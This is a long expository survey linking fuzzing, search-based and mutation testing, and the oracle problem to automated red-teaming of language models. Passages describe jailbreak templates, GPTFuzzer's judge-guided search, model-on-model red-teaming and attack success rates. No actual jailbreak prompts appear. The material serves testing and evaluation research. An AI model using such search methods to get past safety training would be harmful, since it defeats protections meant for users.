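# Software fuzzing and search-based testing as precedents for automated red-teaming of language models

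## What fuzzing and automated red-teaming have in common

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program generates many inputs, runs the system under test (the program or model being tested) on each one, and watches for failures. The name comes from Barton Miller and colleagues, who in 1990 described a tool that sent streams of random characters to other programs. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Automated red-teaming, which is newer than fuzzing, uses programs, often language models, to search for inputs that cause misbehaviour.

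Some red-teaming tools are openly modeled on fuzzers. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) bases its design on AFL, a widely used fuzzer for ordinary programs. But fuzzers were developed for software that crashes when something goes badly wrong, and whose code has branches that a tool can count. A language model returns fluent text whether or not the content is harmful, and it runs much the same arithmetic for every prompt. Testers could therefore carry over some parts of fuzzing to language models but had to find substitutes for others.

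### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on huge collections of text to predict the next word from the words before it. To produce a reply, software adds a predicted word to the passage, runs the model again, and repeats. The text that a user supplies is called the prompt. A model with only this training will continue almost any passage, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's replies, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Safety training is the part of this further training that aims to prevent harm by teaching the model to decline certain requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

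Safety training makes some replies more probable and others less, but it doesn't guarantee any of them, so a model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers meant this training to prevent. Yu and colleagues separate the harmful question from the template, the text placed around it. The model may refuse the bare question but answer it inside the template. Models also fail without a jailbreak, for example when a chatbot insults someone who asked an innocent question.

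For years people did this testing by hand, so it covered only the attacks they could imagine. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users had provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, an attack the company admitted it had overlooked. Automation for language models began in earnest with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one model to write test questions, a second to answer them, and a classifier to pick out the offensive answers.

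### The fuzzing loop

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. Their survey covers dozens of tools, and most of those that alter existing inputs follow a five-step loop.

1. Choose a seed. A seed is a starting input, usually a well-formed one, such as a valid image file for a program that displays images. The seed corpus is the growing collection of inputs that the tester keeps and varies. Fuzzers need seeds because random bytes rarely get far: an MP3 player will reject almost any random file while parsing it, and a check as simple as "does this 32-bit number equal 42?" passes a random guess once in about four billion tries. The choice among seeds matters as well. When Householder and Foote made one fuzzer favour the settings, seeds included,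 that had produced the most bugs per run, Manès and colleagues report, it found 85% more unique crashes over five million runs of a video tool.

2. Mutate it. A mutation operator is a rule that turns one input into a new one. Typical operators flip a few bits, add a small integer to a number in the file, delete or copy a block of bytes, or insert values that often cause trouble, such as 0 and −1. Each changes only a fraction of the seed, so the result is still valid enough to get past the parser and odd enough to upset the code behind it.

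3. Run the system on the new input. Speed counts for a great deal here. The developers of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, ask users to make the code under test fast and as deterministic as possible, so that one input always produces one behaviour.

4. Ask the oracle. A test oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour in a test is a failure. Fuzzers mostly rely on crashes, though the literature review *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026) also lists hangs, failed assertions and any other misbehaviour that a tester's oracle defines.

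5. Decide what to keep. Feedback is the information from a run that determines whether the new input joins the corpus. The usual feedback is code coverage, a measure of which parts of a program's code a set of tests has run; many fuzzers record it by counting jumps between blocks of code, as *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) describes. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps an input for further variation when it reaches code that no earlier input reached.

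When the oracle reports a failure, the fuzzer built into the Go programming language tries to shrink the failing input to the smallest one that still causes the error, then saves it. A programmer finds and fixes the faulty line, then runs the saved input again to confirm the fix. The input stays in the corpus as a regression test, which checks that the old bug has not returned.

### Oracle and feedback

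Steps four and five are easy to mistake for one step because both evaluate the same run. The oracle determines whether the run was a failure, and feedback is used to decide whether to keep the input.

An oracle needs some source of knowledge about what a program should do. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years. If a tester runs it on 1900 and gets "false", the answer is right, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but the tester has to know that rule to recognize the answer as correct. Fuzzers avoid this problem by checking only for crashes, which are wrong in any program and which the operating system reports automatically. A crash oracle therefore passes a function that wrongly returns "true" for 1900. It can also miss memory errors. Manès and colleagues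 describe an input that overwrites a pointer with another valid address, after which the program runs to its end and returns a wrong result. To catch such errors, engineers use sanitizers, which are additions to the program that abort it when they detect one, so that the error shows up as a crash.

Fuzzers use coverage feedback to decide which inputs to keep and build on, even when those inputs cause no failure. In a toy example from LLVM, a function crashes only if its input starts with the characters "HI!", which it checks one after another. A random three-byte guess has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. Starting from an empty corpus, libFuzzer keeps new inputs at tries 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696. None of them crashes the function, but each reaches one more piece of it, and libFuzzer builds the crashing input from them. Go's documentation shows the log of an ordinary twelve-second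 session in which the fuzzer executed 1,386,684 inputs, kept 21 as "interesting" and found no failure.

The separation between feedback and oracle is a convention, and some tools blur it. The fuzzer BFF, for example, also adds crashing inputs to its seeds. The separation matters because mistakes in the two have different effects. Feedback can be crude, and a poor signal only slows the search. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media* (He, Tang and Chen, 2026) requires only that the signal correlate with progress towards the goal. A poor oracle makes the results wrong, because it reports bugs that do not exist or misses real ones, and more computing time does not help.

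### The same loop around a language model

For a language model, the oracle is a judge: a classifier or another language model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Testers then usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If a tester sends N prompts x₁, …, x_N and receives replies y₁, …, y_N, and the judge J gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

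attack success rate = (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ).

When Perez and colleagues sent half a million machine-written questions to a chatbot, their classifier marked 18,444 replies as offensive, a rate of 3.7%. The accuracy of that rate depends on the classifier. For example, a classifier that caught every offensive reply but wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones would give a rate of 3.7% for a chatbot whose true rate was about 1.7%. Perez and colleagues treat both false alarms and missed failures as limits of the method, and consider missed failures worse.

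People disagree about what counts as a failure in conventional software as well as in language models. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that a software system has one true oracle, because engineers may have different ideas of correct behaviour, though its definitions go on to assume that they agree. Fuzzers could ignore such disputes as long as they looked only for crashes, but testers looking for harmful text have no equally clear sign of failure.

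An attack success rate is also a poor measure of how many weaknesses a model has. Perez and colleagues later trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every offensive reply it drew. Under their most aggressive setting, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The success rate had risen about elevenfold, largely because of one pattern. Software testers have the same problem and a partial remedy. According to the *Glossary* of ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing service, the service groups duplicate crashes by a signature computed from the stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. The method is imperfect because one bug can crash a program in several places. Harmful text has no stack trace, so testers need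 another way to decide whether two harmful paragraphs come from the same flaw.

Code coverage gives a fuzzer little feedback when the target is a language model. The code that runs a neural network multiplies and adds the same large arrays of numbers for a cooking question and for a jailbreak, so a single prompt covers nearly all of it and later prompts add almost nothing. Yu and colleagues instead use the judge both to detect successful attacks and to guide the search. Their tool adds a template to the seed pool if it succeeds and discards it otherwise. In the "HI!" example, that rule would have discarded all four near misses and left the fuzzer to search at random. The tool still reached high success rates against the models of 2023, which failed often.

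A fuzzer can separate the feedback that guides its search from the oracle's verdict on whether an attack succeeded when the target returns more than text, such as a confidence score. A plain-text refusal doesn't include one. A fuzzer by He and colleagues searches for rewordings of a social-media post that change the stance a classifier assigns to it, while a human reader would still understand the post the same way. It uses the classifier's confidence in its original label as feedback, keeping rewordings that lower it, and stops when the label changes, which is the oracle's verdict.

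Random output also complicates testing. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested picked each next word at random from the more probable candidates, as chatbots commonly do, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The developers of libFuzzer ask for determinism for the sake of efficiency, but here the system under test is itself random, so a single run doesn't settle whether an input causes a failure.

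The table lists the parts of the loop and the work around it, with the questions each raises when the system under test is a language model.

| | Fuzzing a program | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Valid sample files or messages, plus inputs kept during the run | Should a search start from known jailbreaks, ordinary questions or descriptions of harm? |
| Mutation operators | Flip bits, change numbers, move or delete blocks | What can alter a sentence and leave its purpose intact? |
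| Choice of the next seed | Prefer small, fast, rarely used or previously productive seeds | How can a search exploit what works without repeating one trick? |
| Feedback | New code coverage | What can mark a near miss when every prompt runs the same code? |
| Oracle | A crash, a hang, a failed assertion or a sanitizer's alarm | Who or what judges a piece of text, and how often is the judge wrong? |
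| What a "bug" is | A fault in the code, which many failing inputs may share | Is each jailbreak a bug, or a symptom of a wider weakness? |
| Repair | Correct the code, rerun the failing input, keep it as a regression test | Does further training remove the weakness or only the known inputs? |
| When to stop | At the first failure, at a time limit, or when new coverage dries up | What does a search that finds nothing more say about the failures that remain? |

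## Mutation testing, search-based testing and the oracle problem, 1976 to 2015

A random 32-bit number equals 42 about once in four billion tries. When a program checks for 42 in a single comparison, coverage feedback helps little, because no new code runs until the guess is exactly right. Search-based testing gets past such checks by treating test generation as optimisation. The tester writes a fitness function that measures how close an input came to the goal, and a search algorithm looks for inputs that improve the score. For the check on 42, the fitness function can be the distance |x − 42|, where lower is better. An input of 7 scores 35 and an input of 40 scores 2, so 40 is the better starting point for further search, although both fail the check.

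### Distances to a branch

Search-based testing is older than fuzzing. In the 1970s the established way to find an input for a chosen path through a program was symbolic execution, in which a tool writes each variable as a formula in the inputs and solves the equations and inequalities along the path. The algebra becomes difficult when a program uses arrays. If the code sets a[i] to 0 and a[j] to 1, the value of a[i] depends on whether i and j are equal, which a formula alone may not settle. Miller and Spooner's *Automatic Generation of Floating-Point Test Data* (1976) proposed numerical maximisation instead, and used a sorting method and a matrix routine as examples.

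McMinn (2004) describes the method in the survey *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*. The tester picked a path, wrote a straight-line version of the program containing only that path, and replaced each condition with an estimate of how close it was to being true. A single function combined these estimates and was negative while any condition failed and positive once all of them held, so a standard numerical routine could be used to increase it.

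Korel (1990), in *Automated Software Test Data Generation*, ran the program itself instead of a straight-line copy, so that the value of every array index was known, and monitored which branch it took at each condition. When a run left the intended path, he computed what testers now call the branch distance, which measures how far the condition was from going the required way. For a = b the distance is |a − b|, and for a ≤ b it is a − b. His procedure then adjusted one input variable at a time. It moved the variable up and down by a small amount, and if either move lowered the distance, it took larger steps in that direction until the distance stopped falling.

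Suppose the steps double each time and the search for 42 starts at x = 7. The procedure tries 6 and 8, and 8 is better. It continues to 10, 14, 22 and 38, overshoots at 70 and goes back to 38. It then tries 37 and 39, and 39 is better. It continues to 41, overshoots at 45 and goes back to 41. It then tries 40 and 42, and reaches the target on the fourteenth run.

The search wastes runs when a program has many inputs. One of Korel's example programs finds the smallest and largest of selected numbers in an array of 100. The first condition the search had to change depended on element 39, so it first increased and decreased each of the 38 elements before it, which took 76 runs and had no effect. Korel therefore added an analysis that traces which inputs influence the condition.

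The procedure can also get stuck, because it never gives up a condition it has already met. McMinn's example is a target behind three nested conditions: a = b, then b = c, then c < 0. If all three variables start at 10, the first two conditions already hold, but lowering c alone breaks b = c, so the search fails. Later researchers turned to algorithms that tolerate temporary setbacks. Simulated annealing accepts an input that is worse by δ with probability e^(−δ/t), where t is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Genetic algorithms, which Xanthakis and colleagues first applied to this problem in 1992, keep a population of inputs, combine pairs of them, make small random changes, and favour the fitter ones as parents.

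These algorithms may try inputs that leave the path early, so they also need a measure of progress along it. The approach level is the number of required conditions that still lie between the input and the target, not counting the one at which the run went wrong. Wegener and colleagues combined the two measures in 2001:

fitness = approach level + ν(branch distance).

Lower fitness values are better. The function ν scales the branch distance to between 0 and 1, so that it never counts for more than one approach level. Wegener and colleagues used a logarithm, and d/(d + 1) is a common, simpler choice. The table shows the calculation for a target that is reached only if y > 0 and then x = 42.

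| Input | Condition that fails | Approach level | Branch distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 42, y = −5 | y > 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.83 |
| x = 7, y = 3 | x = 42 | 0 | 35 | 0.97 |
| x = 40, y = 3 | x = 42 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| x = 42, y = 3 | none | – | – | 0 |

The top row has the worst score even though its x is right, because the program never reached the comparison with x. An earlier scheme by Pargas and colleagues counted only the conditions that went the right way. It would give 7 and 40, in the second and third rows, the same score, so the search would have to move at random.

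Even the combined formula needs conditions that contain a usable number. Programmers often store the result of a comparison in a true-or-false variable, called a flag, and branch on it later. If the flag is true only when d = 0, every other value of d gets the same score, and McMinn notes that evolutionary search then does no better than random search. Harman and colleagues handled some of these cases by rewriting the program so that the branch tests d = 0 directly, then discarding the rewritten copy once they had their test. A distance can also be misleading. Suppose a program sets r to 0 when d = 0 and to 1/d otherwise, and the target requires r = 0. As d grows, r shrinks towards 0, so the search moves towards larger values of d and away from the only solution, d = 0.

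A search for jailbreaks that gets back only "refused" or "complied" has the same problem as a search against a flag. In *Search-Based Software Engineering and AI Foundation Models*, Sartaj, Ali and colleagues (2025) write that a search generally needs a score that someone can define and a computer can calculate quickly. They doubt that this is always possible for natural language. Speed matters because a search may need tens or hundreds of thousands of evaluations, and a score that takes one minute to compute allows only 1,440 a day without parallel machines. Later evolutionary searches over prompts had to find other ways to meet both requirements.

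### EvoSuite and whole test suites

A tester usually wants a set of tests that covers as much of the program as possible. The obvious method is to search for each branch in turn, but some branches are impossible to reach, and a search can spend its whole budget on them. Fraser and Arcuri (2013), in *Whole Test Suite Generation*, had their tool EvoSuite evolve entire test suites for Java classes instead. A Java class is a unit of code that groups data with the methods, or functions, that work on it. EvoSuite gives a suite T the score

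fitness(T) = |M| − |M_T| + Σ_b d(b, T),

where |M| is the number of methods in the class and |M_T| the number that the suite runs. The sum goes over all branches b. The term d(b, T) is 0 if the suite covers the branch, and 1 if the suite runs the condition fewer than two times. Otherwise it is the smallest branch distance that any test achieved, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The suite has to run a condition at least twice because a single run can only go one way, and a search that pushed it the other way would lose the branch it already had.

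In experiments on 1,741 classes, EvoSuite reached up to 188 times the branch coverage of a search that aimed at one branch at a time. The same researchers tested it on 100 randomly chosen open-source projects, the ten most popular on the SourceForge website, seven industrial projects and 11 generated ones in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Automated Unit Test Generation Using EvoSuite* (2014). Branch coverage averaged 71% per class, and the results depended on which software they chose.

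In two controlled experiments, with 49 and 48 participants, testers who used EvoSuite covered more code than those who wrote tests by hand, but there was no measurable improvement in the number of bugs they found. EvoSuite completes each test with an assertion, a check on the result, but it takes the expected value from the current behavior of the class being tested. If the class is wrong, the assertion treats the wrong result as correct, and a person has to notice the error.

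### Mutation testing

A test suite can run every line of a program without checking any results, in which case it has full line coverage but detects only crashes. Mutation testing measures whether a suite would detect faults. The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on every mutant. A suite kills a mutant when at least one test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant.

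Mutation in fuzzing changes the input, whereas mutation testing changes the program to evaluate its tests. A mutation operator in mutation testing is a rule for altering code, such as replacing "and" with "or", deleting a statement, or replacing part of a condition with "true".

In the leap-year function, replacing the condition "not divisible by 100" with "true" produces a mutant that returns true for every year divisible by 4. A suite that tests only 2023 and 2024 passes on both versions, so the mutant survives, which shows the tester that the suite is missing a case. Adding a test for 1900 kills the mutant. To kill a mutant, a test must reach the altered code, the alteration must change the program's state, and that change must affect a result the test checks.

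Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971, and DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward published it in 1978 in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. Their mutants contain trivial slips, while real faults are often more complicated, so they needed reasons to think that tests that kill mutants also find real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so small changes to a program resemble the mistakes people actually make. The coupling effect holds that tests that detect all the simple faults will also detect most of the complex ones, because complex faults are built from simple ones. Both are empirical claims, and the second matters more for the method's value because it extends the result from planted slips to faults that nobody thought to plant.

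Some mutants can't be killed at all. If a program takes the absolute value of x, a mutant that takes the absolute value of −x gives the same result for every input. So does a mutant with a change in code that never runs. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and they leave them out of the mutation score:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Suppose a tool makes 120 mutants, 20 of them are equivalent, and the suite kills 75. The score is 75/100, or 75%, and the 25 non-equivalent survivors point to gaps in the tests. If the tester left the equivalent mutants in, the score would be 62.5% and the suite would look worse than it is. No algorithm can identify equivalent mutants in every case, so testers often have to inspect the survivors by hand. This work and the computation needed to run the suite on every mutant are among the main obstacles to using the method.

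In the 2014 paper *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, René Just and colleagues studied 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared the mutants killed by test suites that detected it with those killed by suites that did not. For 73% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the other tests had missed. Suites with higher mutation scores were better at finding the real faults, even when code coverage was held constant. These results support the coupling effect for most faults, but 17% were not coupled to any mutant, often because the fix replaced an algorithm or removed code. A high mutation score is therefore weakest as evidence that a suite can find design faults.

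Mutation testing assumes that someone can plant a small, meaningful fault in part of a system, such as a line of source code. Changing one of a language model's billions of parameters does not meet this assumption, because the change does not correspond to a mistake that a developer might make. Researchers who later planted faults in models to grade testers did so mostly through training.

### Programs whose right answer nobody knows

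Branch distances help find test inputs, and mutation scores grade tests that already include checks, but neither supplies the correct output for a new input. Elaine Weyuker described this problem in 1982 in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Many useful programs are non-testable, often because people wrote them to find answers they didn't know, and others because they produce too much output to check. Weyuker observed that testers then rely on simple cases with known answers, or accept any output that looks plausible. She also described a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification, whose results testers can compare with those of the first.

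In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr and colleagues surveyed the literature on test oracles. They distinguished oracles from formal specifications, oracles that testers derive from other material, such as documentation or earlier versions, and implicit oracles such as crashes. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. They reported that automating the oracle had received much less attention than automating the inputs.

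Even implicit oracles can need interpretation. In *1600 faults in 100 projects*, Fraser and Arcuri (2015) used EvoSuite to look for undeclared exceptions, which are errors that a Java method raises without listing them in its definition. EvoSuite found twice as many of these failures as random testing did, but only two out of five classes with such exceptions had actual faults. In the others, EvoSuite had broken a rule that the programmer had never written down, for example by passing an empty value to a method not meant to receive one. When a single method crashes on an arbitrary argument, the mistake may therefore be the caller's, whereas a whole program that crashes on an external file nearly always has a bug.

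Fuzzing still depends heavily on crashes to detect bugs. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 fuzz drivers from Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. A fuzz driver is a short program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Of these drivers, 63.9% relied on crashes alone, and only 18.9% checked whether the code's results were right.

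### Differential testing

Weyuker's second program is the basis of differential testing, which William McKeeman described under that name in 1998. The tester gives the same input to several programs that ought to behave identically and investigates any disagreement. The method suits software with one public standard and many implementations. In 2014 Brubaker and colleagues used it to test the libraries that check websites' identity certificates, with test certificates built by randomly combining pieces of real ones. If one library accepted a certificate and another rejected it, that suggested at least one of the libraries was wrong.

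A disagreement between programs doesn't show which one is at fault, and if they all share an error, they won't disagree. The comparison also requires each input to have only one correct output. The C standard leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined, so two correct compilers may treat them differently. Yang and colleagues, who reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in 2011, had to design their program generator to avoid such cases. Two chatbots almost never answer a question in the same words, so a literal comparison would flag nearly every pair of replies, and testers need a judge to decide which differences matter.

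### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, needs only one program. Instead of checking each result, the tester checks a relation that must hold between the results for different inputs. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still run the program on 1 and on π − 1, about 2.1416. If the program returns 0.8415 for one and 0.7 for the other, at least one answer is wrong. Testers call the starting input the source test case and the input they derive from it the follow-up test case. Since any x will do, a fuzzer can supply millions of source cases, and the relation acts as the oracle for all of them.

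A correct program must satisfy the relation, but an incorrect one can too. A program that returned 0 for every angle would pass, and so would one that returned the square of the sine. Testers therefore combine several relations. Adding sin(−x) = −sin(x) would expose the squared version, but not the one that always returns 0.

Even this relation holds exactly only in mathematics, because computers store numbers with limited precision and no stored number equals π exactly. A correct program returns 0 for the sine of 0 and about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the sine of the stored π. A test for strict equality would report a bug where there is none, so the tester sets a tolerance, which should come from an analysis of the rounding error. Programs that work with whole numbers or bits avoid this problem. Qian and colleagues give the example of a driver that computes a checksum, a short number for detecting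 corrupted data, first over an entire input and then piece by piece, and requires the two results to be identical.

Finding relations takes knowledge of what the program is for, and Qian and colleagues had language models propose them. From ten fuzz drivers, the models produced 3,475 relations. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 77.3% applied, so a plausible relation can still be unusable. They then had the models build the relations into 12,351 new drivers, about half of which were valid. In three-hour runs, these covered 18.7% more jumps between blocks of code on average and triggered 1,528 unique crashes, though these crashes do not necessarily correspond to separate bugs.

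A tester might propose that a chatbot that refuses a harmful request should also refuse a reworded version. This relation sounds reasonable, but it fails if the rewording makes the request harmless, and rounding analysis cannot determine how much change in meaning is acceptable.

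## Coverage-guided fuzzing, 1990 to 2022

The first fuzzer looked only for crashes and hangs, so it needed no second program or metamorphic relation to check outputs against. One of its makers had logged in from home over a dial-up line on a stormy night and noticed that stray characters from the noisy line were crashing ordinary UNIX programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed up with an experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which a journal published in 1990.

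### Random characters

Their program, fuzz, produced streams of random characters, which a script fed to one utility after another. The streams were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, with or without unprintable characters and zero bytes. After each run the script checked for a core file, the copy of a program's memory that UNIX saves when the program crashes. A program that seemed stuck usually got five more minutes before it was counted as hung. Runs that neither crashed nor hung counted as successes, whatever the program had printed.

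The researchers tested 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX, though they tried only one utility on one of the versions. On each of the other six, 24% to 33% of the utilities tested crashed or hung. IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing, had the lowest share of failures, 12 of 49, but the researchers judged it as prone to these errors as the rest. The failing programs included the two most popular screen editors. Most of the causes were simple mistakes, such as writing past the end of an array or following a pointer without checking it. One bug came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 had used to get into many machines.

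Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the experiment thirty years later with the same test for failure. Wilson (2021), in a review with the same title, reports that 9 of 74 programs failed on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS, and that the causes had not changed. Wilson sees little improvement, although these failure rates are roughly half the earlier ones.

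### A program that crashes on one word

Random characters rarely get past a program's first few checks. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) illustrates this with a program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". The program compares the characters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Each character can take 256 values, so random guessing needs about 256⁴, or 4.29 billion, tries.

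Now suppose the fuzzer changes one randomly chosen character of its newest seed on each try, and keeps the result only if it reaches a new comparison. To pass the first check, it must pick the first position (a 1 in 4 chance) and put a "b" there (a 1 in 256 chance), which takes about 1,024 tries. The fuzzer then keeps a word such as "bill" and needs about another 1,024 tries to turn it into "ball". All four steps take about 4,096 tries, roughly a million times fewer than blind guessing.

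The fuzzer saves tries by keeping inputs that reach new code and discarding the rest. If it always built on its latest variant, it would soon lose its progress, because from "bill" it has an almost 1 in 4 chance of overwriting the "b" and only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the "a" right. The saving also depends on the program checking one character at a time. If the program compared all four at once, no partial match would reach new code, and the fuzzer would again need billions of tries unless it could follow something like a branch distance.

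### American Fuzzy Lop

Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), named after a breed of rabbit, in November 2013. He described it as "a collection of hacks that have been tested in practice" in *Technical Details*, a guide to AFL's internals that the maintainers of its successor, AFL++, still host but mark as outdated.

AFL records jumps, called edges, between blocks of code, where a block is a run of instructions with no branch inside it. When the compiler builds the program under test, AFL gives each block a random number and inserts a few instructions, called instrumentation, at each branch point. As the program enters a block, these instructions combine the block's number with half the previous block's number to pick a position in a 64-kilobyte table, and add one to the entry there. The halving ensures that a jump from A to B and a jump from B to A land on different entries.

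Recording edges lets the fuzzer distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order. For example, a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E share only the edge from A to B. Zalewski considered this distinction worth recording because security bugs come more often from an unexpected order of events than from reaching a new block. The table is small enough for the fuzzer to read in microseconds, but different edges sometimes land on the same entry. This affects about 1.5% of edges in a program with 2,000 branches and about 30% in one with 50,000.

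AFL counts how many times a run takes each edge and sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. Running a block twice instead of once changes the range, but running a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not. AFL keeps a mutated input if its run takes a new edge or if the count for a known edge falls in a range not seen before for that edge. It ignores the overall path because a loop can produce an endless number of paths through the same few blocks.

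The fuzzer adds each input it keeps to the corpus without removing the parent, so the corpus can hold inputs that exercise incompatible features of a file format. For most programs, the corpus grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. The fuzzer kept only 10–30% of these because they reached a new edge, and the rest because they changed how many times the program took an edge.

To measure what this feedback contributes, Zalewski started AFL from a dummy text file and ran it on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to text files.

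| Feedback | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only | 156 | 163 |
| None, one round | 182 | 205 |
| None, comparable number of rounds | 228 | 265 |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges and counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

AFL reached almost eight times as many blocks as a blind fuzzer in a similar number of rounds. In a second test, Zalewski removed the random mutations and started from a valid list of changes. AFL reached 1,452 blocks and blind fuzzing reached 1,101, so the gap was much narrower when the starting file already had the right structure. AFL also found the only crash in that test. Zalewski, who developed AFL, ran both tests on the same program.

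### Mutation and trimming

AFL first makes small changes to each new seed, such as bit flips, in a fixed order. This stage tends to produce crashing inputs that differ only slightly from harmless ones. Next, in the "havoc" stage, AFL applies between 2 and 128 random changes at once, some of them to whole blocks of bytes. If it goes through the entire queue without finding new coverage, it starts splicing. It cuts two inputs at arbitrary points, joins a piece of one to a piece of the other, and applies havoc to the result.

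None of these operators depends on what the bytes mean. A user can give AFL a dictionary of words, such as the keywords of a query language, and AFL can also detect some words itself. If flipping any byte in a short sequence changes the program's path in the same way, the program is probably comparing that sequence with a fixed value. AFL inserts these words at random, and coverage feedback picks out the combinations that form valid statements.

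AFL also tries to keep files small and runs short. It deletes blocks from each kept file and accepts a deletion only if the edge record stays the same, which shrinks files by 5–20% on average. Programs process smaller files faster, and a random change to a smaller file is more likely to hit an important part. AFL loads the program once, pauses it, and copies the paused process for each input, which is usually 1.5 to 2 times as fast as restarting the program each time.

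### Which seed to fuzz, and for how long

For every edge, AFL picks the input that best combines a short running time with a small file size. These favourites form a set five to ten times smaller than the corpus, and AFL skips most of the other inputs. It also sets how many variants to make from each seed, a number that Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury call the seed's energy. AFL gives a seed about the same energy each time it fuzzes that seed, often around 80,000, which takes about a minute.

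Böhme and his co-workers found that much of this effort was wasted. In a ten-minute run on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, 30% of the paths found were exercised by only one input each, while the busiest 10% were exercised by between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs each. Many of the busy paths reject invalid files. In their example of an image library, 90% of the variants of a valid image might take the rejection path, compared with 99.999% of the variants of an invalid one. As the corpus fills with invalid files, a fuzzer with constant energy spends more and more time on inputs that are rejected.

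Their extension, AFLFast, starts each seed with little energy and raises it each time the seed comes up again:

energy(i) = min( (α(i)/β) · 2^s(i) / f(i), M ).

Here α(i) is the score AFL gives seed i based on its speed, coverage and age, and β is a constant greater than 1. s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, f(i) is the number of inputs generated so far that took the same path, and M is an upper limit. A seed therefore gains energy quickly if few inputs have taken its path, and gets less if many have.

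The "bad!" program shows why it helps to start with few variants per seed. Each step toward the crash takes about 1,024 variants on average. If AFL makes 65,536 variants from every seed, it finds the crash after about 262,000. A schedule that starts at one variant and doubles the number each round has made 1,023 after ten rounds, so it moves on from each seed at about the right time and needs roughly 4,000 variants in total.

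Böhme and colleagues report that in eight 24-hour runs on nm, AFLFast exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times as fast as AFL, and found three more that AFL did not find in any run. A team preparing for a hacking contest between machines compared the two fuzzers on 150 programs, and AFLFast exposed errors 19 times as fast on average. In one run, AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed, and AFL found four that AFLFast missed. AFL++ now offers power schedules based on AFLFast.

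AFL's other design choices have had less scrutiny. *Registered Report* describes nine experiments that test those choices separately on FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. Its preliminary results link some choices to coverage or bugs found, and others to usability and reliability.

### Sanitizers

Whether a bug crashes a program depends partly on the machine. Miller and colleagues noticed that reading through a null pointer crashed a program on a Sun 4 but went undetected on a VAX. Reading past the end of an array likewise causes a crash only if the address lies outside the memory that the operating system has given the program. Otherwise the program reads whatever is there and continues.

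AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers described in 2012, makes these errors visible. It adds a check before each memory access and keeps a record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may touch. It puts forbidden bytes around every array and marks released memory as forbidden too. If the program touches a forbidden byte, AddressSanitizer prints a report and stops the program. Programs typically run about half as fast with these checks. Other sanitizers look for other errors, such as arithmetic whose result the C language leaves undefined.

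The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let anyone request a copy of up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, which could include private keys. The server kept working afterward, so a fuzzer that watched only for crashes would have missed the bug. In 2015 Hanno Böck showed that AFL could have found it when combined with AddressSanitizer.

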